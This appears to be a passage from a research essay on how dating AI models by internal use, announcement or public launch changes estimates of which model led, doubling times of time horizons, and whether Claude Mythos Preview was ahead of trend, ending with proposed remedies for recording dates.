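If o3's lead began when OpenAI announced it, o1 led for only three days, Gemini 2.5 Pro never led, and o3 had the second-longest lead, at almost six months. On that dating, OpenAI stayed ahead throughout the winter and spring instead of trading the lead with Google within weeks.

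However, in this second story OpenAI gets credit in December for a score that only the April model earned. The December model did very well on ARC-AGI, but that is one benchmark, and Epoch's index combines more than 50. The December model might have scored higher or lower on the index than the April model did. The announcement date would suit a study of which developer the public had reason to think was ahead, while Epoch's date is better for a study of which model people could use.

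The change to o1's own date is harder to dismiss. OpenAI put o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December, which Epoch lists as the model's publication date, but Epoch's release date is 17 December, when a later version reached the API. ChatGPT subscribers could use a form of o1 for 110 days before Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it. A lead that long would contradict Epoch's finding that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days or more, although Epoch scored the later version.

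Even o1's second place depends on its exact release date. o1 led for two days longer than o1-mini, so o1-mini would have come second if OpenAI had released o1 two days later.

GPT-4's record for the longest lead depends much less on the choice of date. Epoch ends the lead on 29 February 2024, the date in Claude 3 Opus's technical name, but Anthropic launched Opus on 4 March. Using the launch date extends the lead to 356 days. Also moving the start to 7 February 2023, when Microsoft began offering an unannounced version of GPT-4 in Bing, extends it to 391 days. With any of these dates, GPT-4 led for longer than any later model.

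The scores also add some uncertainty. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and says that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also recalculates old scores as new benchmarks arrive, so the list of leaders may change slightly even if nobody revises a date.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

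Dates matter most when researchers use two models released close together to estimate the speed of progress. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an informal estimate put its time horizon at 34.4 hours, compared with 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a 5.7-fold increase, or about 2.5 doublings. The time per doubling is:

doubling time = days between the models ÷ log₂(ratio of their time horizons)

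Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026. The later date could be any of three.

| Date for Mythos-level ability | Days after Opus 4.6's release | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February | 19 | Under 8 days |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | 61 | 24 days |
| Public launch of Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 124 | 49 days |

The same 5.7-fold jump can therefore look more than six times as fast, depending on which dates are used. The effect is this large because the models are so close together in time. Moving the later date from 7 April to 9 June adds 63 days, which doubles a 61-day gap but would lengthen a two-year gap by only 9%, so a badly chosen date at one end distorts a long trend much less.

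The 8-day figure is clearly unfair, because it compares the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview with the day the public got Opus 4.6. People discussing the estimate at the time objected even to the 24-day figure, because Opus 4.6 had probably had its own internal preview before February. If Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 for 42 days before release, as they did with Mythos Preview before its announcement, the internal dates would also be 61 days apart and the doubling time would again be 24 days.

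The 49-day figure compares two public launches, but it uses Fable 5 as a substitute for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic released the newer model to the public instead. If Fable 5 was stronger than Mythos Preview, the public got more than a 5.7-fold increase by 9 June, and 49 days is too long.

However, the choice of date can't explain most of the apparent acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a 5.7-fold increase takes about 267 days. The jump would be on trend only if Fable 5 had reached the public at the end of October instead of in June.

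The time horizon is the weaker part of the calculation. The estimate came from the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, where Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Mythos Preview 93.9%. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published about four weeks after the announcement, notes that OpenAI had found faults in at least 16.4% of the problems. A model might therefore be unable to score above 83.6% without luck, cheating or memorised answers. Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, so its score is a poor basis for estimating how long a task it can do. METR's tasks can't confirm an estimate of 34 hours either, because they are unreliable above 16 hours.

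*How good is Mythos?* uses a better method. It estimates how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend across many benchmarks and all developers. On the benchmarks that Epoch uses, the estimate was about one month ahead, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, and adding a few other benchmarks raised the estimate to two months, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months.

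The analysis acknowledges that the comparison behind its result is "not apples-to-apples", because it dated Mythos Preview by its system card and every other model by general availability. It cites o3 as an earlier example of a developer showing off impressive results months before release, and notes that small groups of companies often get models weeks before everyone else.

At first, nobody knew when the public would get a comparable model. Fable 5 launched 63 days after the announcement, so we can now estimate how much the choice of date changes a measured lag.

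| Comparison | Dated 7 April, as published | Dated 9 June, Fable 5's launch |
|---|---|---|
| All developers, Epoch's benchmarks | 1 month ahead | 1 month behind |
| All developers, with SWE-bench Pro and others added | 2 months ahead | On trend |
| Anthropic's models only | 5 to 7 months ahead | 3 to 5 months ahead |

Compared with the trend for all developers, the model's whole lead disappears, because the public received this level of ability about when the trend predicted, or slightly later. Epoch later scored Fable 5 at 161.0, between the two estimates for Mythos Preview (160.35 and 161.5), which suggests the substitution is reasonable. But these scores come from different editions of the index, so the match could be partly luck.

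The jump remains when Mythos Preview is compared only with earlier Claude models. *How good is Mythos?* got the 5 to 7 months in the last row from a chart in Anthropic's system card, which uses the company's own version of Epoch's index. That version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders can't fully reproduce its scores.

Anthropic used this chart to test whether its progress had sped up. It split the line of its best models in two at a breakpoint, fitted a straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the breakpoint as before it, depending on where the breakpoint was placed.

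The highest ratio, 4.3, comes from putting the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, which leaves only Mythos Preview after it. The later slope then depends almost entirely on the number of days between the two models. If Anthropic plotted Mythos Preview at 7 April, moving it to 9 June would cut the ratio to about 2.1. The lower ratio, 1.86, would fall by less because its later line covers a longer period.

Anthropic said the error bars for Mythos Preview were large, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it well, and that a different reasonable set of benchmarks could make the jump look bigger or smaller. It didn't know whether the faster pace would continue. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from earlier models, but said it could not publish the details that would support this.

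The jump seems to have been a one-off. The next Claude model, Opus 4.7, came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and was almost exactly on the old trend line, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes the jump to Mythos's larger size and argues that the correct way to measure the jump is to compare Claude models with each other.

That is the right comparison for deciding whether Anthropic had sped up. It can't show whether AI as a whole had, because a company slightly behind its competitors can jump ahead of its own trend just by catching up. For the industry as a whole, whether Mythos Preview was ahead depends on which date is used.

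*Opus 4.7 Part 1* also suggests that Mythos Preview was "probably" evaluated on a longer delay than other models. If this means Anthropic had the model for unusually long before the date on the chart, Mythos Preview would be even further ahead on internal dates than it looks, which is the opposite of the correction in *How good is Mythos?*. Both corrections could be right, since a model's date can be early by the standard of other models' public launches but late by the standard of their internal dates.

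### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to date every model by the same event. This removes the worst errors, such as the 8-day doubling time, and it would have prevented the problem in *How good is Mythos?* if Mythos Preview had launched publicly. But some models never reach the chosen stage, so the researcher has to leave them out or use a substitute. Leaving out Mythos Preview would hide an important model, while using Fable 5 in its place requires assuming the two are about equally capable.

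Dating every model by the same event also fails when delays change over time. Suppose developers held models for 30 days before public launch at the start of a year and for 105 days at the end of it. A year of internal progress would then be spread over 440 days of public launches. Measuring progress only by public launch dates would underestimate its internal speed by about 17%.

Recording several dates for each model is more useful because readers can choose the ones that fit their question. A good record would have separate fields for internal use, first outside access, announcement, gated preview, general availability and withdrawal. It would also give the model version for each date and score. Epoch's two columns show the 117-day difference for o3, but a reader could still attach the April model's score to the December date.

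More fields also mean more blanks. Epoch's data for its analysis of leads includes a row for an early version of Mythos Preview with no date or score. A blank is better than a guess, but it can't be plotted on a chart, and people who need a complete dataset will tend to use the column with the fewest gaps, usually the date of the announcement or the public launch.

When a researcher knows which event matters but not when it happened, reporting a range is more honest than picking a single number. Anthropic's staff must have started using Opus 4.6 before its release on 5 February 2026, and probably after the release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. The internal gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was therefore at least 19 days and probably no more than 92. If the 5.7-fold estimate were right, the doubling time on internal dates would be between 8 and 37 days.

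A range is less useful when its two ends are counted from different events. Reporting that open models caught up with o3 in "286 to 403 days" would suggest that the lag might be 340 days, but nothing relevant happened 340 days before Kimi K2.5 came out. A study should say which event it counts from.

The main objection to all these remedies is that developers seldom disclose internal dates. Even if every database had a field for internal use, this would make it hard to measure how long developers keep capabilities to themselves. The dates they do disclose may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic gave the exact date for Mythos Preview while explaining an unusual safety review, and a developer has less reason to describe the internal history of an ordinary model. An average of the disclosed delays could easily be too long.

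Researchers can still work out how large an error in the dates would have to be to overturn a result.

| Result | Error in the dates that would overturn it |
|---|---|
| o1 had the second-longest lead | 2 days |
| Open models fell further behind, from three months to four | About 30 days |
| Mythos Preview was 1 to 2 months ahead of all developers' trend | About 30 to 60 days |
| Mythos Preview was 5 to 7 months ahead of Anthropic's own trend | About 150 to 210 days |
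| GPT-4 had the longest lead | About 150 to 175 days, if the error is in Claude 3 Opus's date |

This test requires only a sense of which delays are plausible, not internal dates. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got Fable 5. A difference of that size between two models' delays would overturn the first three results in the table but not the last two.
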